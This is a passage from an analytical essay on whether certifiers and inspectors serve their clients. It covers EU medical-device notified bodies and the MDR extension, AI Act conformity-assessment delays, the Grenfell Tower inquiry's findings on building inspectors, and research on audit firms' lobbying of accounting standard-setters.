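In its *Notified Body position paper on MDR/IVDR Implementation* (December 2021), Team-NB warned of an "extreme bottleneck". Only 25 bodies were designated under the MDR, compared with 51 under the main directive it replaced. They had issued 502 MDR certificates by September 2021, and most certificates issued under the old laws would expire in the first five months of 2024. Pandemic travel restrictions had also delayed factory audits. In one count, bodies had spent 143 days on first audits under the new laws and 2,769 on audits under the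 old ones.

Capacity fell less sharply than the number of notified bodies, which had been 51. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, noted that the 30 bodies designated by 2022 already managed about 80% of the existing certificates (MDCG, 2022). The missing bodies were mostly small. But the remaining ones had to redo nearly all of their earlier work to a higher standard.

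Manufacturers quickly used the warning. In April 2022, their associations quoted the notified bodies' prediction of "inevitable extreme certification bottlenecks" in the *Medical technology industry joint paper on the MDR implementation* (2022), published by the German industry association BVMed. This is the amplification that Abbott and colleagues describe.

Assessors and manufacturers both had an interest in a delay, because a company whose certificate lapses stops selling the product and soon stops paying for audits of it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the deadline was impossible. Two of Team-NB's other requests are harder to explain as a favour to clients or to itself. It asked the authorities to designate more notified bodies faster, which would have increased competition for its members. It also preferred a "progressive roll-out" of the MDR to another general postponement,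 and suggested tolerating expired certificates only where a body had already accepted the manufacturer's application, which would not have helped companies that had done nothing.

Regulators first tried to increase the notified bodies' capacity without changing the law. In August 2022, MDCG's *Transition to the MDR and IVDR* (2022) set out 19 measures, including steps to make assessors available and to get manufacturers ready. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, while 21,376 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and the deadline. At their current pace, the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then, a third of the number expiring. New certificates do not replace old ones one for one, and some manufacturers were going to drop products anyway, but neither factor seems likely to have closed a gap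 of 14,000.

### What the extension changed

The Council of the EU's *Transitional provisions for certain medical devices and in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2023) records that the Commission proposed an extension in January 2023 and that Parliament adopted its position on 16 February. The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, now have until 31 December 2027, and most others until 31 December 2028. The MDR's substance stayed the same. The Commission did not prepare a new impact assessment, citing urgency, so it relied heavily on notified bodies' reports of their own workload. Those bodies had estimated that they could finish by December 2027.

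To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract by 26 September 2024, according to BioMed Alliance (2024), a group of European medical societies. The manufacturer also needed an MDR quality system, and its device had to remain safe. These conditions were close to what Team-NB had suggested in 2021. They suited a shortage of capacity because they gave more time only to companies in the queue.

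Team-NB's own totals give some idea of whether the warning was right. They cover only its members, which had issued 81% of all MDR certificates by the end of 2025, according to its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The last column shows the change from the previous year.

| End of year | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 | 712 |
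| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 1,547 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 2,434 |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 4,810 |
| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 4,270 |

If members issued certificates evenly through 2024, they had issued about 6,900 by the original deadline, which scales up to roughly 8,500 for all notified bodies. That is a little above the forecast of 7,000 but only about 40% of the certificates that would have expired. The extension removed some of the pressure to hurry, so nobody knows how many certificates the bodies would have issued without it. But the warning looks correct, because they would have had to more than double their output to meet the original deadline.

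It was a less complete account of the cause. According to IPN, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and product together, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58% of the process. In a 15-month assessment, that is almost nine months that extra assessors would not shorten. Team-NB (2023) had said much the same after the extension, which it called "generous". Team-NB was confident that its members could finish in time, but complained that many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. Its public criticism of its members' clients suggests that it was not speaking only for them.

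By 2025 the shortage had eased so much that notified bodies were cutting staff because they had less work (Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). Yet Team-NB's members had about 12,000 more applications than certificates. If each of those led to one certificate, members would need until late 2028, almost three years, to issue them all at the 2025 rate. Some applications will fail or lapse, and many must be waiting for documents from manufacturers. But if those documents all arrive in 2027, notified bodies may again report a bottleneck, caused partly by their own staff cuts.

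### Where assessors and manufacturers disagree

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform that would set time limits for assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). It would also reduce the checks themselves. By then there were 51 notified bodies for devices and 19 for diagnostics, according to the text circulated by the Council of the EU, so a shortage of assessors was no longer a strong argument.

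The responses from Team-NB and MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, are the best available evidence on whether the notified bodies were industry proxies. The table draws on Team-NB's April 2026 response and MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026).

| Proposed change | Team-NB | MedTech Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates no longer expire after five years | Opposes it, because renewal catches outdated designs | Strongly supports it and calls renewal an "artificial bottleneck" |
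| Notified bodies sample fewer technical files | Opposes a general cut, but would relax checks for companies with a good record | Strongly supports it for lower and medium-risk devices |
| Unannounced audits are no longer routine | Opposes it | Supports matching audits to risk |
| "Well-established" technologies face lighter checks | Wants a narrow definition or a closed list | Wants only reportable safety incidents to count against a device |
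| Companies submit documents electronically | Supports it | Supports it |

According to Team-NB, a notified body now reviews the files of 5 to 15% of the devices in each medium-risk group, and the reform would reduce this to a single device at the outset, even though a group often contains more than 100. If 10 files in a group of 100 are seriously deficient and the body picks at random, it has a 10% chance of finding a deficient file if it reads one, about 42% if it reads five and about 82% if it reads fifteen. MedTech Europe replies that the safety requirements themselves would not change and that less routine paperwork makes real warning signs easier to see. That could be true of cutting duplicate reviews, but a notified body can't see warning signs in a file it hasn't opened.

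Team-NB objects that the text would remove the requirement for unannounced audits, while MedTech Europe points out that under the same text notified bodies would keep the power to carry them out. But a body that carries out more optional audits than its rivals gives its clients a reason to leave. Team-NB has a similar concern about well-established technologies, where it fears a "race to the bottom" in which bodies have to underbid one another in deciding whether a device qualifies. An association of assessors is thus conceding that competition for clients can affect its members' judgement.

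PIP's history supports Team-NB here, because PIP had prepared for announced visits. Team-NB warned in *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) that scrutiny could fall below the level of the old directives. This is plausible for unannounced visits, since the Commission had recommended them in 2013, before the MDR existed.

Team-NB is not simply the manufacturers' proxy, since it could have pleased them by welcoming the reform. But its positions fit its members' commercial interests quite well, because its members sell every audit it defends. It also argues that assessors lose competence if they do too few assessments, which may be right but could justify almost any amount of auditing.

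Team-NB's financial interest is clearer in its objections to the rules for notified bodies themselves. The reform would cut fees by up to half for micro and small companies, which Team-NB says make up more than 77% of its members' clients, and would have joint teams assess each notified body every two years. Team-NB opposes both changes. As one alternative to the two-yearly assessments, it suggests joint assessments only "for cause", with annual national supervision continuing. Yet it opposes relying more on for-cause checks of manufacturers, because it says they find problems too late. The two positions are less inconsistent than they sound, since notified bodies would still be supervised every year, but MedTech Europe could make the same defence because manufacturers would also keep their annual audits.

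Team-NB's argument about costs has a similar weakness. It called the Commission's estimate of €2.1 billion in savings on conformity assessment unrealistic because all notified bodies together earned only €475 million in 2024. Lower fees alone could not produce the whole saving. But Team-NB also says that fees make up less than about 7% of manufacturers' regulatory costs and that most of those costs are for the manufacturers' own staff, so a reform that saved staff time could save far more than the bodies earn.

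Two of Team-NB's proposals deserve more weight than its general opposition to fewer audits, because they would give its members less work. The first concerns the plain summary of safety evidence that manufacturers of some implants must publish and a notified body must validate. The reform would exempt some of these manufacturers, but Team-NB would rather have companies publish the summaries without validation than stop publishing them. The second would reduce surveillance for a manufacturer that passes two periodic reviews, over about six years, without major problems. Team-NB developed the idea of varying the checks into a detailed scheme for diagnostics in its *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (June 2026).

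Team-NB has also said that the reform's own timetable is too short (Taylor 2026, *Euro Roundup*). It complained, among other things, that notified bodies would get no transition period for new rules on how they quote prices. Those rules apply to the notified bodies themselves, so a regulator should treat this objection like any other company's.

The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. Parliament's health committee had largely kept the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The member states' health ministers agreed their own position on 8 December (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*). Parliament and the member states still have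 to agree on one text, and until they do, the existing MDR and its extended deadlines apply.

### What patients gain and lose

For patients, the main objection to the extension is that it keeps devices on sale under the rules that failed to catch PIP. Some implants can reach patients until the end of 2027 without any assessor having checked them against the MDR's clinical requirements. The gap is wider for diagnostics, because about 80% of products had never had a third-party assessment. Team-NB reports that many of these have very poor documentation, and expects that manufacturers will not submit a significant number because the tests cannot meet the new requirements. If so, patients are better off without some of the products that the stricter law removes from the market.

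Patients can also suffer when a useful device disappears. In 2022 the Commission listed patients and health professionals, as well as industry, among those calling for urgent action. MedTech Europe, an industry association, cites two surveys. In a January 2023 survey by the BioMed Alliance, half of clinicians had experienced problems with the availability of devices since the MDR began. In a 2025 survey of hospital pharmacists, half said shortages made it harder to give patients the best care. The association chose which figures to cite, and neither shows that certification caused the shortages. In January 2023 most of the old certificates were still valid, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had disrupted supply chains. But manufacturers may stop making a device well before its certificate expires if they don't plan to renew it, so the MDR could still have been partly responsible.

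The figures on certificates and the fear of shortages supported a delay, because thousands of devices, safe or not, would otherwise have become illegal to sell on the same day. They are a much weaker argument for ending routine renewals in 2026, when notified bodies have staff to spare.

### High-risk AI: standards before assessors

The notified body comes from product law, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 seldom requires one. The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or assessing loan applications. Developers assess most of these systems themselves. The exception is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, which developers may assess themselves only if they fully apply standards or specifications that the EU has recognised. Otherwise they need a notified body, or a public authority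 in its place for uses such as policing and border control.

The second group is AI in products that already need a third-party assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices. That assessment also covers the AI. A notified body for medical devices can assess the AI if its national authority has checked that it also meets the AI Act's requirements for independence and expertise.

The legislators wrote the Act's requirements in general terms and left the details to harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no error rate. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, biometric systems need assessment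 by a notified body, which has no agreed criteria to apply. Two bodies could reasonably set different error rates, and a developer could hire the one with the easier test.

Another worry was that there would be too few assessors. The AI Act's rules for designating notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. A body that applied that day and waited 842 days, the average under the MDR, would have been designated on 22 November 2027. The AI Act's procedure is simpler and should be faster, but the MDR shows that a two-year preparation period can leave little time.

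In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify digital regulation. Euronews (2025) reported that the rules for stand-alone systems would be delayed until December 2027. The stated aim, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the necessary standards, specifications and guidelines before the obligations began. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied six days later.

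The obligations have new, fixed start dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of their developers and users (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules for designating notified bodies stay in force, so member states can use the extra time to build capacity.

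A shortage of notified bodies cannot justify most of this delay, because the developer of a CV-sorting system does not need to use one. Only the missing standards can justify it, and they are a weaker justification for a company that assesses itself, since it may show compliance in other ways. The EU's 2023 extension for device makers came with conditions, including a contract with a notified body, but AI developers get more time automatically. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their developers later change the design significantly, so a longer delay exempts more systems.

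For AI in medical devices, the assessors have again asked for more checking than the manufacturers want. According to Medical Device Network, the December 2025 reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk category. MedTech Europe supports a single assessment under device law and asks for a timetable for bringing the AI Act's requirements into it. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, criticised the member states' position of 8 December for reducing independent checks and lowering safety requirements for AI. Like Team-NB, it proposed lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record. TÜV companies sell these assessments, so their opposition is no more disinterested than Team-NB's, but it contradicts the idea that they say whatever their clients want.

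A less conspicuous part of the reform, which may matter more, would let more low-risk medical software into class I, where the manufacturer needs no notified body. MedTech Europe wants to widen that class further. Under the current AI Act, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Moving a diagnostic app into class I would therefore exempt it from both notified-body assessment and the AI Act's high-risk requirements, without anyone having to show that either was infeasible.

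## Grenfell Tower: private building inspectors and the rule on combustible walls

Europe's notified bodies took their complaint about the 2024 deadline to the people who could change it, but English building inspectors who had trouble with a fire-safety rule wrote guidance that gave their clients easier ways to comply. On 14 June 2017, a fire spread over the outside walls of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The final report of the public Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the *Phase 2 Report* (September 2024), examines the inspectors' guidance at length, although nobody used it on the tower.

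### Who inspected buildings

For more than thirty years, English developers could have their work checked against the Building Regulations by the local council or hire a private "approved inspector" to do it. Either one examined the plans, visited the site at intervals and issued a certificate at the end. A private inspector could not order changes, only refuse the certificate or cancel its notice, and the job then went back to the council.

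The largest private inspector was the National House Building Council (NHBC), founded in 1936 to improve the quality of new homes. NHBC has no shareholders and keeps its surpluses, but it inspected buildings through a profit-making subsidiary, which did about 60% of approved inspectors' residential work. NHBC also sold more than 80% of the warranties on new homes. As an insurer, it stood to pay for defects, which should have made it stricter than a firm that earned only inspection fees.

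Councils and private inspectors knew that clients might shop for a lenient inspector. In 2008 their professional bodies formed the Building Control Alliance (BCA), partly to agree on how to read the regulations. Steve Evans, NHBC's building control manager, who chaired the BCA's technical group, told the Inquiry that councils and private inspectors had not wanted to compete on technical standards. A shared reading prevents clients from shopping for a lenient one, but it protects residents only if it is sound.

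### What the guidance required

The law required only that an external wall "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance called Approved Document B described two main ways to show this for buildings with a storey more than 18 metres up. The developer could use insulation of "limited combustibility", such as mineral wool, under paragraph 12.7, or have a laboratory build a large section of the complete wall and set fire to it, in a test known as BS 8414. One pass criterion was that the temperature about a storey above the fire must not rise by 600°C for thirty seconds or more during the first fifteen minutes. A pass applied only to the wall tested, so a developer who changed the panels or the supporting frame needed another test.

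Many developers wanted plastic foam insulation, which helped them meet energy-efficiency targets. A popular foam, Kingspan's K15, was combustible. It had passed one test on a masonry wall in 2005, yet inspectors across the industry approved it for towers with steel frames. They relied on a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier. In the certificate, the BBA advised anyone planning to use K15 above 18 metres to ask Kingspan, and in a version published in July 2013 it wrongly stated that K15 could be used in accordance with paragraph 12.7.

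By November 2013 John Lewis, NHBC's only qualified fire engineer, had told Evans that NHBC should not be accepting K15 insulation on most of the buildings it inspected. Another colleague warned that refusing it would cause a major problem with customers, and pointed out that mineral wool was the only insulation that would comply. The rule was therefore technically feasible, but meeting it meant using a product developers liked less.

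Testing was a more serious difficulty. Developers were combining frames, foams and panels in many ways, and a test rig could take five months to book. For many years only one British organisation could run the test, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997. Lewis accepted that testing every kind of wall containing K15 would have occupied BRE for months. An inspector could have used figures to show the government that there was too little testing capacity.

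### An opinion in place of a test

At a meeting with NHBC on 15 November 2013, the façade consultants Wintech mentioned that other inspectors had accepted a "desktop study", in which an expert uses results from similar walls to judge whether an untested wall would pass. Lewis had never come across one for an external wall. Within hours he had drafted a note that included desktop studies as a route to approval, and Evans took the draft to the BCA in December.

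The Building Control Alliance's *Use of Combustible Cladding Materials on Residential Buildings* (2014) kept Lewis's three options almost unchanged. The first option was to use materials of limited combustibility throughout the wall, including the outer panels. This was stricter than the common industry reading. The BCA also told inspectors not to accept rigid foam boards under paragraph 12.7. The second option was the full test. The third was a desktop study by an accredited laboratory, supported by test data the laboratory already held.

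A careful expert with enough data can sometimes make such a prediction, and the Inquiry did not rule the method out. But nobody at NHBC had asked BRE whether or how it could make reliable predictions for whole walls. The Inquiry found no evidence that the BCA had checked this either, and called the third option "irresponsible".

A year later, the Building Control Alliance's *Use of Combustible Cladding Materials on Buildings Exceeding 18m in Height* (2015) let any "suitably qualified fire specialist" write the study, without defining the qualification. The supporting tests still had to come from an accredited laboratory. The guidance also added a fourth option, a fire-engineering assessment of the whole building, which Approved Document B already allowed. NHBC's *Revised guidance for combustible materials in cladding systems* (2015) advertised the result to builders as "practical solutions".

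Evans and Lewis said that the pool of authors was widened because the laboratories could not keep up with requests for studies. The Inquiry found no document from the time that supported this, and no mention of it in the minutes of NHBC's meeting with BRE in November 2014. The Inquiry concluded that NHBC more probably wanted to help developers get approval on time. Even a real shortage would have been a reason to wait or to accredit more laboratories, since it could not make an unaccredited specialist's opinion more reliable. Lewis said that the quality of the studies began to drop after the change.

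### NHBC stops asking for the study

NHBC kept approving K15 for tall buildings until February 2015, when it told Kingspan that it would require evidence under the BCA's note. Kingspan's lawyers threatened legal action. The new policy covered projects from 1 January 2014, and NHBC still accepted Kingspan's word for older ones. Lewis conceded to the Inquiry that K15 had been just as combustible before that date.

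Developers then kept sending NHBC the same desktop study with small changes for each project, and NHBC decided that it no longer needed to see one for common designs. NHBC's *Acceptability of common wall constructions containing combustible materials in high rise buildings*, published in July 2016, listed three types of wall that NHBC would accept without a study. One had a steel-framed inner wall, a cement board, foam insulation and an outer layer of aluminium composite panels, which are two thin metal sheets around a core that may be plastic. The panels needed a Class B fire rating, and the foam could be K15 or a rival product, Celotex's RS5000.

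NHBC cited a "significant quantity of data" from fire tests and desktop studies. According to the Inquiry, NHBC published the note without input from organisations such as BRE. Diane Marshall, NHBC's head of technical services, conceded that she knew of no BS 8414 test that the relevant panels had passed. NHBC had drawn a general conclusion from studies that were themselves predictions. Many of those studies were copies of one another, and the copies added no evidence about fire.

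### Which documents could have affected Grenfell

Kensington and Chelsea council, not NHBC, inspected Grenfell Tower's refurbishment. Both of the BCA's guidance notes appeared while the project was under way, so the council's inspector could have read them. According to NHBC's *Written Closing Submissions for Phase 2, Module 6*, he first saw the guidance after the fire, and neither the architects nor the contractors used it. If he had followed its first option, he would have had grounds to reject both the foam and the plastic-cored panels.

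The 2016 note came too late to affect the tower, as NHBC presented it at a conference on 7 July 2016, the day the council issued the tower's completion certificate. The timing matters because of the products in Grenfell's new walls: RS5000, a little K15, and aluminium panels with pure polyethylene cores that were supposed to have a Class B rating. NHBC has since admitted that it did not know such a panel could carry that rating. The tower would not have matched the note's whole specification, which called for a steel-framed inner wall, and NHBC maintains that Lewis would have turned it down.

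One misleading document did reach a Grenfell contractor. On 27 August 2014 Celotex sent the cladding firm Harley a shortened report of RS5000's successful fire test. Celotex had left out of the report that it added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards to the test wall. No commercial building would have had these boards.

### What the Inquiry found about the laboratories and certifiers

In February 2014, RS5000 failed its first test at BRE. The Inquiry found that Phil Clark, who managed BRE's test hall, advised Celotex on how to improve the wall for a second attempt. It also found that he knew about the extra boards in that attempt and deliberately omitted them from BRE's report. Clark denied both. BRE had never trained him in what impartiality required, and two colleagues reviewed his report without asking about the boards. The Inquiry saw evidence that, in some cases, BRE wanted to accommodate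 existing customers at the expense of rigour.

BRE also advised the government, and in 2001 it had run a large-scale test on aluminium panels with polyethylene cores. The Inquiry calls the results striking, but BRE did not clearly warn the department responsible for building rules how dangerous the panels were, and the department never published the results. After privatisation, the department had told BRE to keep to its contracts and not to volunteer policy advice, an arrangement that can leave a government without warnings it did not commission.

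The BBA had to attract manufacturers as customers and also satisfy people who relied on its certificates. The Inquiry traced the BBA's failures to this conflict. It issued K15's first certificate without assessing how the product behaved in fire, and it let Kingspan supply the wording on fire performance.

Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council inspectors, made similar mistakes. It certified that K15 could "be considered a material of limited combustibility", which was false, and adopted wording that manufacturers suggested. Once their association treated manufacturers as customers, public inspectors had the same weakness as private ones. The Inquiry accepted that Kingspan and Celotex had deceived the certifiers, but thought more rigorous procedures would have protected them.

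The Inquiry concluded that NHBC "failed to ensure that its building control function remained essentially regulatory" (quoted in Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*). Lewis and Marshall had denied that customers' reactions influenced the decision to keep accepting K15, but Evans eventually acknowledged that those reactions had. Lewis agreed that "working with" the industry, instead of holding it to proper standards, had a corrupting effect on inspectors. NHBC was often angry with Kingspan but kept approving its product anyway. This form of capture required no bribe or instruction from Kingspan, so a search for secret payments would miss it.

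### NHBC's defence

NHBC made its case in June 2022, before the Inquiry reported. It accepted that it had relied too heavily on K15's certificates, acted too slowly and issued deficient guidance in 2016. It denied putting commercial interests before safety.

NHBC's first argument was that Approved Document B was unclear. In 2013 a coroner who investigated an earlier fatal fire, at Lakanal House in London, called it "a most difficult document to use". The Inquiry largely agreed and blamed the department. In June 2015 Evans asked Brian Martin, the official in charge of the document, whether paragraph 12.7 covered the outer panels as well as the insulation, and Martin replied that he could not give a formal view. But this ambiguity concerned the panels, while the paragraph plainly covered insulation. NHBC knew that K15 did not meet it, so the unclear wording is a poor excuse for approving the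 foam.

NHBC also argued that the government knew what NHBC was doing. The department received the BCA's drafts, and Martin wrote in June 2016 that he was "comfortable with the principles" of its guidance. He attended the conference where NHBC launched its own note, and according to NHBC he raised no objection. It was also government policy at the time for inspectors to work in partnership with builders.

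This is a stronger argument, but officials did not know everything NHBC knew. In July 2014, after Martin had warned NHBC that some people wrongly thought foam insulation was of limited combustibility, Evans assured him there was no reason to suspect buildings with K15 were at risk. That autumn Barbara Lane of the engineering firm Arup told Evans that combustible materials on residential buildings were "an accident waiting to happen", but NHBC did not correct what it had told Martin. Martin could have asked more questions, and the Inquiry criticised him for repeatedly failing to tell senior officials about serious risks.

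Finally, NHBC said that it had been stricter than its rivals and that refusing K15 would have achieved little, because councils would have approved it anyway. Its example was a development called Apex, where it refused a warranty because of plastic-cored panels. The council had already certified the building, and another insurer took the fee. Apex supports NHBC's claim that it sometimes turned business away. It also shows how an assessor that is stricter than its rivals can lose fees when clients are free to choose another. But NHBC had unusual influence, and it now accepts that refusing K15, even if no one else did, might have forced the industry to act sooner.

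### Changing a rule by interpreting it

NHBC could have told the government that paragraph 12.7 ruled out the foams builders were using to meet energy targets, and that there were too few test rigs for builders to rely on testing instead. The department would then have had to reject the objection or consult on a change. Arup, fire services and makers of mineral wool could have replied, and a minister would have been responsible for the outcome. Evans thought changing the official document could take two or three years, whereas Lewis's draft became industry guidance in about eight months.

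The BCA published the notes and officials saw drafts, but nobody in government had to decide whether to change the rule. Raising no objection to a draft did not amount to approving a new rule, and nobody had to produce evidence that desktop studies worked. Paragraph 12.7 also stayed in print unchanged, so a resident who read it would have thought that insulation on a new tower had to be of limited combustibility.

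An open objection might have failed too. The department was short of staff and under political pressure to cut regulation, and it had ignored other warnings. But the department would at least have had to answer a specific question about safety.

When the government considered the matter openly, after the fire, it moved to tighten the rules instead. In the UK Government's *Circular Letter* (2018), officials shared the concern that developers had used desktop studies inappropriately, and reported a consultation on restricting them. A separate consultation that summer led to a ban on combustible materials in the external walls of tall residential buildings, as described in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Government Response to the Consultation*. Ministers may have decided differently after the fire than they would have in 2014, so this does not prove that an earlier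 objection would have had the same result.

### Taking away the choice of inspector

The Building Safety Act 2022 stopped developers from choosing the inspector for higher-risk buildings, which are mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Since October 2023 a public body, the Building Safety Regulator, has overseen checks on all these buildings in England. It may bring in council or private inspectors. Developers also need the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before residents move in.

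This addresses the problem at Apex, because a developer who dislikes the answer cannot go elsewhere for a different one. It would not have been enough at Grenfell, where the inspector worked for the council and the Inquiry found that building control still failed. The early approval and a more expert inspector might have mattered more there than who chose the inspector.

The new regulator has been slow. It is supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks, but in 2025 its decisions commonly took more than six months. Under the old system, a developer could at least switch from a slow inspector to a faster one. The delays hold up new homes and the replacement of dangerous cladding on existing towers, which also needs the regulator's approval. Residents have to live behind that cladding while they wait.

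## Financial and environmental auditors: lobbying letters and a pay experiment

The Grenfell Inquiry could read NHBC's internal papers and question its staff about why they kept approving a product. A regulator that receives an objection to a rule can rarely do either. Researchers have instead looked for patterns in the behaviour of many assessors. One group of studies examines the letters that American audit firms send about proposed accounting rules. A randomised experiment in India changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories.

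### What an audit firm might want from a rule

American companies prepare their accounts under rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body. FASB publishes a draft of each rule for comment, and the largest audit firms usually respond. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen reduced the number of these firms from eight in 1973 to four by 2003.

An audit firm might write a lobbying letter to please its clients. Managers often like rules that let them choose between accounting methods, and a company's managers and board decide whether to keep its auditor. A firm might also write to protect itself. Investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and a figure the auditor checked against a contract is easier to defend in court than a manager's estimate. Finally, a firm might want good accounting.

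The letters can help to show whether auditors are trying to please clients, which usually means asking for flexible rules, or to avoid lawsuits, which means asking for strict ones. Self-protection is harder to distinguish from good accounting, because an auditor afraid of lawsuits and a disinterested expert would both object to a figure that nobody can verify.

Clients also differ in what they want. *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1978) explained managers' views on accounting rules by the rules' effects on taxes, regulation, managers' pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs. Its model predicts that large companies may favour a rule that lowers their reported earnings, since high profits can attract political attention. An audit firm that supports such a rule may look independent while helping its largest clients.

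Watts and Zimmerman, in a 1982 working paper, and Puro (1984), in *Audit Firm Lobbying Before the Financial Accounting Standards Board*, each studied auditors using letters on only six proposals. Both studies concluded that audit firms served their own interests more than their clients', according to Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2014), in *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards*. Six proposals can show which side each firm took, but not whether firms change their arguments when lawsuits become more common, and one unusual proposal could change the result. Researchers must also interpret the letters. Buckmaster, Durkee and Stiner, in *A Note On The Reliability Of Accounting Lobbying Studies*, complained that none of the studies that analysed the content of FASB's public record reported how often different readers agreed.

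### Thirty-four years of letters

Allen and colleagues collected 737 letters from the largest audit firms on 127 draft accounting standards that FASB issued between 1973 and 2006. They focused on the complaint that a draft would make accounts less reliable, meaning less verifiable and less faithful to the facts. A program found every sentence containing a word such as "reliable" or "reliability", and an assistant read the sentences in context. Letters without the complaint scored zero, and the others scored higher the earlier the complaint appeared, up to nearly one. About a tenth of the letters made the complaint.

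To separate motive from merit, the researchers needed to know which drafts really did reduce reliability. They hired two people with long experience in finance and accounting, who judged each draft without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers then estimated, in simplified form,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \alpha_t + \beta_t B_j + \gamma X_j + \delta\,(X_j \times B_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

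Here $i$ is a letter, $j$ the draft it discusses and $t$ the year. $B_j$ is 1 if the two judges thought the draft reduced reliability and 0 otherwise. $X_j$ measures a possible influence on the firms, such as the number of recent lawsuits against them, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. The important coefficient, $\delta$, is positive if firms complained more about the drafts the judges thought reduced reliability when $X_j$ was high, and negative if they complained less about them.

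| Possible motive | What the researchers measured | Complaints about drafts that reduced reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Lawsuits against the large audit firms in the previous year | More |
| Self-protection | Enforcement actions on accounting and auditing by the securities regulator | More |
| Pleasing clients | Client traits linked to wanting flexibility, such as size and volatile share prices | No significant change |
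| Pleasing clients | Draft affects one industry, and the firm has many clients there | No significant change |
| Pleasing clients | Number of comment letters the draft attracted | More, the opposite of the prediction |
| Supporting FASB | Draft extends "fair value" accounting, which uses estimates of current value | Fewer |
| Supporting FASB | Share of FASB members who came from finance | Fewer |

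Lawsuits had a large effect, with the score rising by about 1.6 standard deviations when lawsuits rose by one. The results were similar when the law changed. After courts made it easier for outsiders to sue auditors in 1983, the firms' complaints matched the judges' assessments more closely. They matched less closely after 1992, when court rulings and legislation began to make suing harder again. They matched more closely again from 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. That last change coincided exactly with the reduction to four large firms, so the study cannot show whether fear of punishment or weaker competition for clients caused it.

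In *Lobbying on Accounting Standards by Auditors* (2015), a summary for lawyers, Allen and colleagues concluded that "auditors' own incentives play a prominent role" in this lobbying. The version they published in 2018 again found no evidence that audit firms lobbied for flexibility on their clients' behalf.

The finding about lawsuits is better supported than the one about clients. Allen and colleagues did not read the clients' tens of thousands of letters, so they inferred what clients wanted from traits such as size. They warn that it would be premature to rule out client influence. Firms made fewer complaints about reliability overall when their clients' traits suggested a desire for flexibility, but the researchers give this little weight because the effect was not significant for the drafts that mattered most.

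The judges' assessments were also rough. Working separately, they agreed on 105 of 145 drafts (72%). The drafts they eventually marked as reducing reliability attracted 28% of the letters, and two people who each marked 28% of drafts at random would agree about 60% of the time. Such errors tend to hide real effects, so they are a bigger problem for a study that finds no effect than for one that finds a strong pattern.

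Client influence could most easily have gone unnoticed in the firms' lobbying on fair value. Fair-value estimates can be hard to verify, yet the firms complained about this less than usual. Allen and colleagues suggest the firms wanted FASB's goodwill for other disputes, but acknowledge that they may also have been helping investment banking and asset management clients who favoured fair value. The firms may also have been protecting themselves, since an auditing standard made managers, not auditors, responsible for the estimates.

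The study covers only public letters. An audit firm can also help a client in private, or by interpreting a rule generously after it is adopted, as NHBC did with the fire guidance. Still, if the large audit firms had been lobbying on their clients' behalf, they should have asked for flexibility most clearly when their clients had the most to gain from it. Allen and colleagues looked for this pattern in several ways and did not find it.

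### An audit that gave the firms more work

The letters on accounting rules provide little evidence about an assessor's other bias, towards rules that require more checking, because accounting rules mainly bind companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, allows a more direct test. It required managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. It also required the companies' auditors to audit those controls, which created a new service that companies had to buy from audit firms.

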